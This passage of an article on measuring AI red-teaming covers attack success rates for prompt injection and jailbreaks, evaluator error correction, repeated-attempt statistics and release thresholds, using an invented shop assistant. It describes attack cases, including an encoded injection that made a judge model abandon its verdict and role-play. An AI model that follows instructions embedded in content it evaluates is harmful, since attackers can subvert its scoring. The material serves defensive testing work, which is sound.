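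Some defences do work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. A filter written in ordinary code checked each response before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The shop could use such a filter to protect its passwords, but checking the assistant's replies for secrets would not stop an undeserved refund.

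### What fixed sets are still good for

Adaptive tests are hard to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most researchers don't release their attack code or models, for fear of misuse, so others can't run the same attack on the next model. The only reproducible open-source attacker they found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios.

An adaptive test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to resist injection, makes claims only about fixed attacks and treats adaptive robustness as a separate question. Its researchers tried an adaptive method, but in most configurations it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly do not count this as evidence that their defence is robust.

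Fixed test cases are better for regression testing, which checks that a change has not reopened an old flaw. If an attack worked in March, failed after the repair in April and works again in May, then, allowing for some randomness, the shop knows that the assistant has changed. If the attacker changed between runs, the shop couldn't tell whether the assistant had got worse or the attacker had got better.

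Even when systems face identical fixed test cases, the results can rank them in the wrong order for anyone worried about a persistent attacker. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded on 0.6% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 2.1% against Claude Sonnet 5, so Kimi K2 looked safer. After adaptation, the rates were 95.4% and 30.7%, respectively. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

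The shop can keep its fixed cases for regression testing and use an adaptive attacker to find new flaws. It can freeze the attacking model, its instructions, its starting strategies and its budget to make the adaptive test more repeatable, though the attacks will still vary from run to run. A frozen attacker also becomes outdated, and the shop should replace it through the same overlapping run it uses to renew its test cases.

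Security testing still needs human attackers alongside automated ones. On a subset of the cases in Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. But Dheekonda and colleagues cite a study of 214,271 attempts that found success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. The way of counting may explain much of this conflict, since a group gets credit for a case if any one member succeeds.

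### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of the probability of success under a particular threat model. A threat model, as they define it, consists of criteria for success, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as resources and information.

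A comparison is conceptually coherent only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would fail this condition however many patients it had, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't make different quantities comparable. Comparing two attack success rates fails in the same way if one counts single responses and the other counts the best of many, or if they refer to different mixes of goals.

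A rate has measurement validity when it accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of supposedly harmful requests, ten of which were about political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. The set's creators had reported success rates above 80% for this class on two OpenAI models, but many of those successes may have been the models answering acceptable questions.

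Giving every system the same test does not guarantee a valid comparison, because an evaluator may make more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's. The conditions for a valid comparison do not apply to red teaming that only aims to show that some failure is possible.

An escape rate is an estimate too, so the same reasoning applies to it. Before the shop compares two seeded escape rates, these things should match:

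| What should match | How a mismatch misleads |
|---|---|
| The severity rule | A borderline flaw counts as critical in one set and not in the other |
| The classes and their weights | The same testers score 12% or 33% |
| The difficulty of flaws within each class | The rate for document flaws is 25% or 40% |
| The testers' knowledge, tools and budget, unless these are what the comparison is about | A stored list misses 55% of document flaws and an adaptive search misses 40% |
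| The rule for counting a flaw as found, including the evaluator | One programme accepts a single success and another requires several |

Field escape rates also need the same observation window and a similar amount of use.

Two companies can rarely meet these conditions, because a flaw in one company's refund tool doesn't exist in the other's product. So seeded escape rates are most useful for comparing testers or methods on the same set, or one company's results over time. Even then, Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mismatches are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the team has kept detailed records. For every flaw in its set, the shop should record the class, difficulty and severity, along with the attacks the testers tried and the result of each. With only the totals of 12% and 24%, it could not have discovered that its testers had improved.

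## Scoring responses and correcting for scoring errors

Every result in those records is based on an evaluator's label. The shop's evaluator marked 120 of the 1,000 attempts in the first run as successes, but some of those probably failed, and some of the other 880 probably worked. Marking failed attacks as successes inflates the attack success rate. Missing successful attacks lowers the rate and can also hide vulnerabilities, because nobody investigates attacks logged as failures.

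### Rules, models, people and direct checks

A direct check looks for the effect of an attack instead of interpreting the response. The shop can search outgoing mail for the fictitious customer's address, or the payment log for a refund that should not exist. A match is strong evidence that the attack succeeded, but finding no match is weaker evidence that it failed, because the assistant may have sent the address in encoded form. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes disguised output as a common attack mechanism, so its evaluator decodes a response before scoring it.

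Direct checks are also necessary when the response does not contain the information needed to score it. In *LLM as a Judge*, an article from the security vendor Trend Micro, Burton, Shala and Das describe a model that recommended a Python package called mlj. The LLM that scored the response did not detect that mlj is a tool for another programming language, Julia. The researchers then had an LLM extract the package names and looked each one up in the official registry. This catches invented packages, though a package that exists may still be malicious.

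A string rule searches the response for fixed text. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. It works well when success means producing particular words, but it is a poor test of whether a model complied with a request. Early jailbreak studies counted any response that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that such a response may contain nothing useful. The garak project publishes error rates for some of its scanner's detectors, as its *Detector Quality Metrics* explains. The "hit recall" and "pass recall" it reports are sensitivity and specificity, but LLMs supplied some of the reference labels.

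A model judge is an LLM that reads the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. It can recognise a refusal phrased in unfamiliar words, but its accuracy depends heavily on how it reaches a verdict. Mu compared six jailbreak evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same underlying LLM for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, reached 85.5% on the second set, but more than a third of the successes it reported there were false. The first set may have favoured JADES because its creators also built that set, but JADES came first on the second set too.

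*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that a judge with 7 to 9 billion parameters can agree with a leading model on nearly four fifths of cases and still under-report successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold. Most responses in such a set can be refusals, which are easy to label, so agreement can be high even when the judge misses many jailbreaks.

The text a judge reads can also contain an attack that works on the judge. Burton and colleagues sent an encoded attack to a model, which harmlessly decoded it and printed the result. When they passed that response to the judge, the judge followed the instructions in it and played a role instead of giving a verdict. The shop should therefore treat any verdict in the wrong format as missing, not as a failed attack.

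Human reviewers are the usual reference for questions of judgment, such as whether advice is dangerous, but they need clear criteria. In a study by Maple and colleagues, nine people independently labelled 40 responses. Their agreement score was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. Reviewers can therefore agree that a response is unsafe but disagree about why.

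### How evaluators changed garak's results

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much a scanner's results depend on its evaluators. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models: Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. With up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model, they collected about 23,000 responses. They set the temperature to 0 to minimize variation in the responses.

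Two evaluators then labelled the same responses. One was garak's default for each category, usually a string rule, and the other was the LLM Grok-4.1, given a general description of what counts as success. They disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

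Disagreement alone does not show which evaluator is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 categories without seeing the other labels. They used its labels as the reference. Averaged over the categories, Garak's evaluators matched the reference labels 72% of the time and Grok matched them 89% of the time. Each category counts equally in these averages, however many responses it contains. The table shows half of the categories.

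| Attack category | Built-in evaluators | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Prompt Inject | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Latent Injection | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
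| **Average of all 22** | **72.4%** | **89.3%** |

The top three rows account for about 60% of the difference between the averages. Without them, the averages would be 81% and 88%. The built-in evaluator's 2% on Misleading is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it and GPT-5.2 were probably applying different definitions of success.

The built-in evaluators did better than Grok in the four categories at the bottom of the table. In three of them, ANSI Escape, AV Spam Scanning and Leak Replay, they also beat two other model judges, GPT-4o and Phi-4. Success in these three probably depends on exact text, which a rule can match more reliably than an LLM can. In the fourth, TAP, GPT-4o and Phi-4 both beat the built-in evaluator. A majority vote of the three model judges averaged 88.1% across the categories, slightly below Grok alone.

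Replacing only the few rules where it helped most raised the average from 72% to 81.9% and added 15 cents to the cost of each scan. The average peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements and then fell slightly. But Erez and colleagues used the same reference labels to rank the replacements and to measure the improvement, so the gain might be smaller on a new scan.

The reference is the weakest part of the study. Erez, the first author, labelled 200 responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of the labels. GPT-5.2 wrongly reported a success ten times and missed a success four times. The sample averages only eight responses per category, and most of the errors were in Encoding, ANSI Escape and Topic, so Grok's lead or deficit in those three is uncertain. In ANSI Escape the gap is only 0.3 points, about one response in 300.

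If GPT-5.2 is wrong on 7% of responses overall, Grok's true accuracy could be from 82% to 96%, and the built-in evaluators' from 65% to 79%. These ranges don't overlap, so the overall ranking would hold even in the worst case. With only 200 samples, however, the error rate could plausibly be 11%, and the ranges would then overlap. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also share mistakes that a person would not make, which would make Grok's measured accuracy of 89% too high.

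The published figures for two categories are also hard to reconcile. In AV Spam Scanning, the built-in evaluator matched the reference on every response and Grok matched it on 97.8%, so the two could have disagreed on at most 2.2%, below the 5% disagreement needed to include the category. Snowball, which is not in the table above, has the same problem. The accuracy and disagreement figures may come from different sets of responses.

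The study is still good evidence that changing the evaluator can change the attack success rate. The attacks and responses stayed the same, so the rise from 72% to 89% came from the change in scoring.

### Correcting the observed rate

If a team knows its evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true attack success rate from the observed one. Let p be the observed rate, θ the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The evaluator marks a response as a success either because the attack succeeded and it noticed, or because the attack failed and it raised a false alarm:

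p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose that 40 of the 500 responses that people labelled for the shop were real successes. The evaluator caught 32 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also labelled 438 of the 460 failures correctly, a specificity of about 95%. For the observed rate of 12%, the correction gives

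θ = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%.

In a run of 1,000 attempts, that means about 93 real successes. The evaluator caught about 75 of them and added 45 false alarms, so it counted 120 successes in total.

An evaluator with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% would catch about 89 of the same successes and raise 91 false alarms, so it would report a success rate of about 18%. If the shop changed evaluators between two quarterly reports, its attack success rate would appear to rise by half. The correction brings both figures back to 9.3%. The second evaluator may still be better for finding vulnerabilities, because it misses about 5 successes instead of 19.

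Lee and colleagues show that evaluator errors make the observed rate too high, on average, when the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), and too low when it is above. For the shop's evaluator, this threshold is 20%. Two versions of the assistant with true rates of 10% and 30% would have observed rates of 12.5% and 27.5%, so the difference between them would appear to be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

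### Uncertainty in the error rates

The shop estimated its evaluator's error rates from a sample, so the corrected rate is less certain than the observed one. An approximate standard error comes from

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of responses scored, m₀ the number of human-labelled failures and m₁ the number of human-labelled successes. With n = 1,000, m₀ = 460 and m₁ = 40, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 13%. Treating the 80% and 95% as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 7% to 12%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small-sample adjustment, which changes the interval to about 6%–14%.

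At low attack success rates, specificity matters more than sensitivity, because most responses are failures:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate when 12% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 9.3% |
| 70% | 95% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 93% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 97% | 11.7% |

Changing the specificity by two points changes the result more than changing the sensitivity by ten points. Lee and colleagues start with about ten human labels of each kind, use them to estimate the two error rates, and then split further labels between the two kinds in the way that should give the shortest interval.

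The formula treats the 1,000 attempts as independent, but the shop ran each of its 50 test cases 20 times. Resampling can allow for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an LLM to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, resampled whole papers 10,000 times and drew a new sensitivity and specificity each time. The middle 95% of the corrected results formed the confidence interval. The shop can do the same with whole test cases.

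### When the correction fails

The correction can give an impossible answer if the error rates were measured on responses unlike those being scored. Maple and colleagues found that their evaluator missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses. In the benchmark, it flagged only 11.08% of responses to ordinary prompts and 18.65% of responses to attacks. The correction would turn the 18.65% into −42%. The error rates were measured on 859 human-labelled responses, which were evidently harder to score than those in the benchmark.

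A slightly negative result can occur by chance if the true rate is close to zero. The shop can then report 0% with a confidence interval, but it should check the error rates if the result is far below zero.

The correction also fails when Se + Sp − 1 is close to zero, because the evaluator then labels actual failures as successes at almost the same rate as actual successes. At exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and the evaluator's labels contain no information about the true rate. This happens, for example, when an evaluator never reports a success. *The Missing Compliance Class* found small judges that reported a success rate of 0.0% on a set where people and larger judges found many successes.

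An evaluator's error rates on one system may not apply to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. On system A, its sensitivity is 76% and its false positive rate is 16%, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. On system B, the error rates are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Correcting both results with the average sensitivity and false positive rate would give 38% and 62%, widening the apparent gap from 14 points to 23 when the true gap is zero.

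In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions from a standard benchmark. A similar correction that used error rates from only one of the models identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each system, along with the difference between systems and its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the error rates are the same, since a small sample could miss a real difference.

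A judge's error rates can also change with the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit based on 6,642 human-verified labels, found that the usual ways of validating model judges do not account for differences in how target models write or for how attacks distort their output. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges gave success rates of 4.4% and 0.3% for the same responses. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all the successes the more lenient judge reported were false.

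The shop's errors cannot be spread evenly either. About 45 random false alarms would have affected more than half of the 50 test cases, but every recorded success came from only 15, so the evaluator probably misclassifies certain kinds of response. A corrected total can be right if the labelled sample contains these kinds in the same proportions as the full set of responses, but it does not identify which successes are false.

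### Auditing an evaluator

People have to read some of the responses to find out how often the evaluator mislabels them. The testing team should group the responses by the evaluator's label and by attack class, then draw a random sample from every group, because a simple random sample would contain few successful attacks and might omit a small class. The audit should exclude responses the team used to tune the evaluator.

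Suppose the shop reviews all 120 responses marked as successes and 220 of the 880 marked as failures, taking a quarter from each class. Two reviewers label these 340 responses separately. They see the written condition for success, the assistant's tool calls and any relevant logs, but not the evaluator's label, each other's labels or the version of the assistant.

The shop then checks how well the reviewers agree. Percentage agreement can mislead when successes are rare. If each reviewer marks 5 of the 220 supposed failures as successes, but they agree on only 2 of them, they still agree on 214 of 220 responses, or 97%. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

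κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 95.6%, so κ is 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A κ this low usually means the condition for success is unclear. The reviewers should discuss examples, rewrite the condition and label a new sample. A third person can settle the remaining disputes, but the shop should keep the original labels and report how much the result would change if those decisions were reversed.

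Suppose the final labels confirm 75 of the 120 marked successes and reveal 5 real successes among the 220 sampled failures. Each sampled failure represents four responses, so the shop estimates that the evaluator missed 20 successes in the full run:

| | Raw audit counts | Weighted to the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Successes caught | 75 | 75 |
| Successes missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
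| Failures labelled correctly | 215 | 860 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 79% |
| Specificity | 83% | 95% |

Without the weights, the shop would overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. The weighted counts also give the run's true attack success rate, 95 in 1,000 or 9.5%, so the shop needs the correction formula only for later runs that nobody has audited. For those runs, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the audited sample is independent of the responses being scored.

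The estimate of 20 missed successes is imprecise because it depends on five cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 46, so the sensitivity could be from 62% to 89%. Reading more of the responses scored as failures would narrow the range.

Attacks on critical flaws need extra review when the evaluator marks them as failures. If the evaluator marks the only successful attack on a critical flaw as a failure, the testers won't know they triggered the flaw, and the shop may release the assistant with the flaw still in it. With a one-in-four sample, there is a 75% chance that nobody reads that response. If 200 attempts targeted critical flaws and the evaluator marked 190 as failures, one person could read all 190 in a little over six hours, at two minutes each.

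These extra reviews can also enter the calculation if each response counts only for itself, not for three others as well. If the reviewers find that the testers triggered one of the 3 critical flaws reported as missed, the seeded escape rate falls from 15% to 10%. The shop should publish that change separately from any improvement in its attacks. It should repeat the audit whenever it changes the evaluator, the assistant's model or the mix of attacks. After changing the evaluator, it can also rescore stored responses with both versions to see how much of any difference in results comes from the scoring.

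## Repeated attempts, sample size and release thresholds

Even with a perfect evaluator, the shop's testers can miss a flaw by giving up too soon. They ran each test case 20 times. If an attack triggers a flaw on 5% of attempts, n independent attempts expose it with probability 1 − 0.95^n, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 95% for 59. (The shop and its figures are still invented.)

For a flaw that triggers with probability p, a 95% chance of finding it takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. When p is small, this is roughly 3 / p.

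| Share of attempts that trigger the flaw | Chance of finding it in 20 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

An imperfect evaluator raises the number of attempts needed. If it catches a random 80% of successes, a flaw that triggers on 5% of attempts produces a recorded success on only 4%. The chance of detecting the flaw in 20 attempts is then 56%, and it takes 74 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. An evaluator with a specificity of 95% also produces about three false alarms in 59 failed attempts, so somebody has to confirm each apparent find.

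Testers can't avoid repeated attempts by setting the temperature to 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) found that testing at 0 understates risk, because many prompts that look safe at that setting produce harmful responses when the model samples at random. The understatement was larger for more capable models. The shop should test at the settings its customers get.

### Attempts that share a cause

The formula fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the assistant stores its first reply to an email and reuses it whenever the same email arrives. Twenty attempts with that email then count as one, and the chance of finding the flaw is 5%, not 64%. A saved conversation or a memory from an earlier test can have a similar effect, so each attempt should start from a clean copy of the assistant.

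*TRACE* (2026), a paper on unsafe responses in long conversations, derives a lower bound that does not require full independence. If each new attempt has at least probability p of succeeding after all earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker who learns from failures may well meet this condition. The stored reply does not, because if the first attempt fails, all later ones fail too.

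When an attack needs several steps, a shared cause can also make a system look safer than it is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one hidden factor determines whether every step succeeds. If all steps succeed 5% of the time and all fail otherwise, a two-step attack works 5% of the time. Multiplying the two steps' success rates as if they were independent would give 0.25%.

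For such attacks, it also matters how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task with ten failed attempts and no successes recorded at each step. They ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the record no longer supports a completion probability of 1% or less, at 97.5% confidence. Counting each try at a single step as one attempt, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but 10 if the attacker keeps the steps already completed. An attacker who can leave text in the shop's order notes and return to it later is closer to the case with 10 attempts. Both answers assume that no step is easier in a real attack than it was in the test, which can't be verified from the test results.

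### What developers report

Some developers publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the documents that report a model's test results. The table compares Anthropic's figures for four Claude models with what the formula would predict if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Predicted |
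|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which attributes them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives the same three numbers but describes them as results from coding environments. The Opus 4.6 results also come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

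Every observed rate is below the prediction, and the gap is widest after 100 or more attempts. The most likely reason is that some test cases are much easier than others. If attacks succeed on 10% of attempts in half the cases and never succeed in the other half, the average is 5%, but no number of attempts will break more than half the cases. The shop therefore can't use a single-attempt average to predict how a persistent attacker would do, and should measure success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts directly.

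Results also depend on the model's environment. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. The 78.6% figure is for a system that operates a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards; with them, it fell to 57.1%.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect injection, and warns that this is a share of test attempts, not the probability of a breach in use. In the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

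### Per-run and pooled rates

Automated testers' results also vary between runs. A per-run rate is the average share of known flaws that a single run finds. A pooled rate is the share that at least one of several runs finds, so it is never lower than the per-run rate for the same runs. Two studies from 2026 show how much these rates can differ. In both, LLMs attacked ordinary software rather than AI systems, so the studies' rates are weak evidence about testing the shop's assistant.

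Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a decoy server with three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could access. The instructions named suitable tools and an order of attack. The last two columns below are calculated from Erdem's counts.

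| Model | Runs that found all three | Per-run rate | Pooled rate over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 83% | 100% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25% | 55% | 100% |

The weakest model matches the best one when it is run enough times. The qwen model found the SQL injection in 44% of runs, so at least one of three independent runs would find it about 82% of the time. A report that gives only a pooled rate without the number of runs hides this difference between the models.

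Claude found all three weaknesses in 61 of 100 runs. Anthropic's overloaded servers cut the other 39 short, so the 61% partly reflects server capacity. Claude's success rate on the SQL injection fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, so the runs were not independent samples with a constant success rate. Erdem first counted the server errors as refusals by the model, then corrected this after checking the logs. Claude also ran at a higher temperature than the other models by mistake.

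Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, and closer to 100 to detect medium-sized differences. A success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 33% to 67% after 30 runs and 40% to 60% after 100. TrustedSec, a security firm that also tested models on ordinary web software, chose 100 attempts per challenge because with ten attempts, success rates of 10% and 30% differ by only two successes.

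The Israeli security firm A Security published the other study in November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the firm generated new web applications, each with 14 planted and validated vulnerabilities, so that no model could have trained on them. It ran its attack system with each of seven models in turn. Each model was run three times on the same 100 leads, so the test measured how well the models exploited suspected flaws more than how well they discovered them.

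DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. GLM 5.3 averaged 86% per run, but it was the only model to find all of them at least once across its three runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash also averaged 86%, but found only 93% across all its runs combined.

DeepSeek is the better choice for a single run, but GLM had found more after three runs because its misses changed from run to run. If DeepSeek had missed a random 7% of flaws each time, three runs would almost certainly have found all 14 flaws in an application. They didn't, so it probably missed the same flaw every time. Repeating the same tester does little to find a flaw like that, and a different tester might help more. Cost also matters. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per validated finding and GLM $10.49, though these figures leave out part of a full scan.

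The percentages for DeepSeek and GLM match 13 and 12 flaws out of 14, respectively. If the score is based on 14 flaws, the 95% interval for one run would be about 69% to 99% for DeepSeek and 60% to 96% for GLM. These intervals overlap too much to rank the two models. A paired comparison, flaw by flaw, would make better use of the same data.

### Intervals for small counts

The shop's seeded escape rate has the same weakness. Its testers missed 3 of 20 critical flaws, or 15%. A Wilson interval suits small counts like these. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

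[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If testing misses 3 of 20 critical flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 5% to 36%. The team can't tell whether its testing misses one critical flaw in twenty or one in three.

If the testers had missed none of the 20, the observed rate would be 0%, but the true rate could still be substantial. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which testers would miss none of the 20 only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)^20 = 0.05 gives r ≈ 14%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the general form of this bound for attacks that a filter misses. With k misses in m cases, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. The bound assumes that the cases are independent draws from the population of interest.

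| Cases with no misses | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

To support a claim that testing misses fewer than 1% of critical flaws, the testing must catch about 299 independent flaws without a miss. If it misses one, the required number rises to 473. Few teams could plant that many distinct critical flaws in one application, and teams that can't should not make the claim.

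Perfect scores in published tests also need an upper bound on the failure rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of the attacks that matter, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which studies when models should decline to answer, reports such bounds beside its counts, including an upper bound of 13% for no errors in 22 cases.

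The 299 attempts in the first table measure how often one attack works, while the 299 flaws here measure what share of critical flaws the testers miss. If testers send one email 299 times without success, that email probably works less than 1% of the time. This result provides almost no information about the testers' miss rate, because it concerns one flaw at most.

### Variants of one flaw

A sample is also effectively smaller if some cases are variants of the same attack. Suppose the shop sends 300 attack emails, made up of 60 ideas in five wordings each, and none succeeds. Treating them as 300 independent cases gives an upper bound of 1%. If all five wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the shop has only 60 independent cases, and the bound is 4.9%.

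Results from real variants are usually partly correlated. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of variants per family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 emails count as 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3%. But nobody can estimate ρ from a run in which every attack failed, so the shop should keep counting each family once.

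Grouping related flaws can raise or lower the escape rate. If the 3 critical flaws the testers missed are versions of one missing permission check, they count as 1 miss among 18 distinct flaws, or 6%. If instead 10 of the 17 they found are versions of one check, the testers missed 3 of 11, or 27%. Before testing, the team has to decide which flaws belong together by asking whether one repair would remove them all.

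### Setting a release threshold

A release threshold is a written rule that states which test results allow a company to release a system. It needs to specify a tolerated rate, a confidence level, the number of attempts per case and the response to any critical flaw found.

The shop decides to accept a seeded escape rate of at most 10% for critical flaws, with 95% confidence. That requires 29 distinct critical flaws in the test copy with no misses, or 46 with at most one miss. Its current set of 20 flaws is too small to meet this requirement, even if testing finds them all.

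The number of attempts then determines whether good testers can pass. Suppose the flaws are hard to trigger, each appearing on 5% of attempts, and the testers have a suitable attack for each. With 20 attempts per case, they would miss 36% of the flaws through bad luck alone. With 59, they would miss 5%, but the chance of missing none of the 29 is still only 23%. With 120, that chance rises to 94%. The shop therefore chooses 120 attempts per case, or up to 3,480 in total with one case per flaw. Testers can stop a case once a person has confirmed a success.

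The team must also choose between the two versions of the rule before it sees any results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that the stated confidence no longer holds if a team picks its sample size or acceptance rule afterwards. Suppose the testers miss one of the 29 flaws, and the team adds 17 more to pass with one miss in 46. If the true escape rate is 10%, allowing this extension raises the chance of passing from 4.7% to 7.2%, above the rule's 5% limit.

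The shop must also decide whether the assistant itself is safe to release, and an average is the wrong criterion for that. One confirmed critical success in 10,000 attempts is an attack success rate of 0.01%, which would satisfy almost any limit on the average. But at that rate, an attacker who sent that email 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop therefore stops the release after any confirmed critical find, whatever the average, until someone has repaired the flaw and tested the repair. The 10% tolerance covers flaws that testing may have missed, so it doesn't justify accepting one that the testers found.

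Testing the repair takes more than a few repeats. Without any repair, an attack that works on 5% of attempts would still fail 59 times in a row about one time in twenty. Where possible, the shop should call the refund tool directly and check that it now rejects the forbidden request. If the repair depends on the model's behaviour, 299 failures in a row would support a success rate below 1% for that attack, but not for a reworded one.

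### Certifying conversational risk

A known-flaw set measures testers against a list. The alternative is to define a large population of possible attacks, draw some at random and bound how often attacks from that population succeed. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called C3LLM, for conversations in which a user gradually steers a model towards dangerous information.

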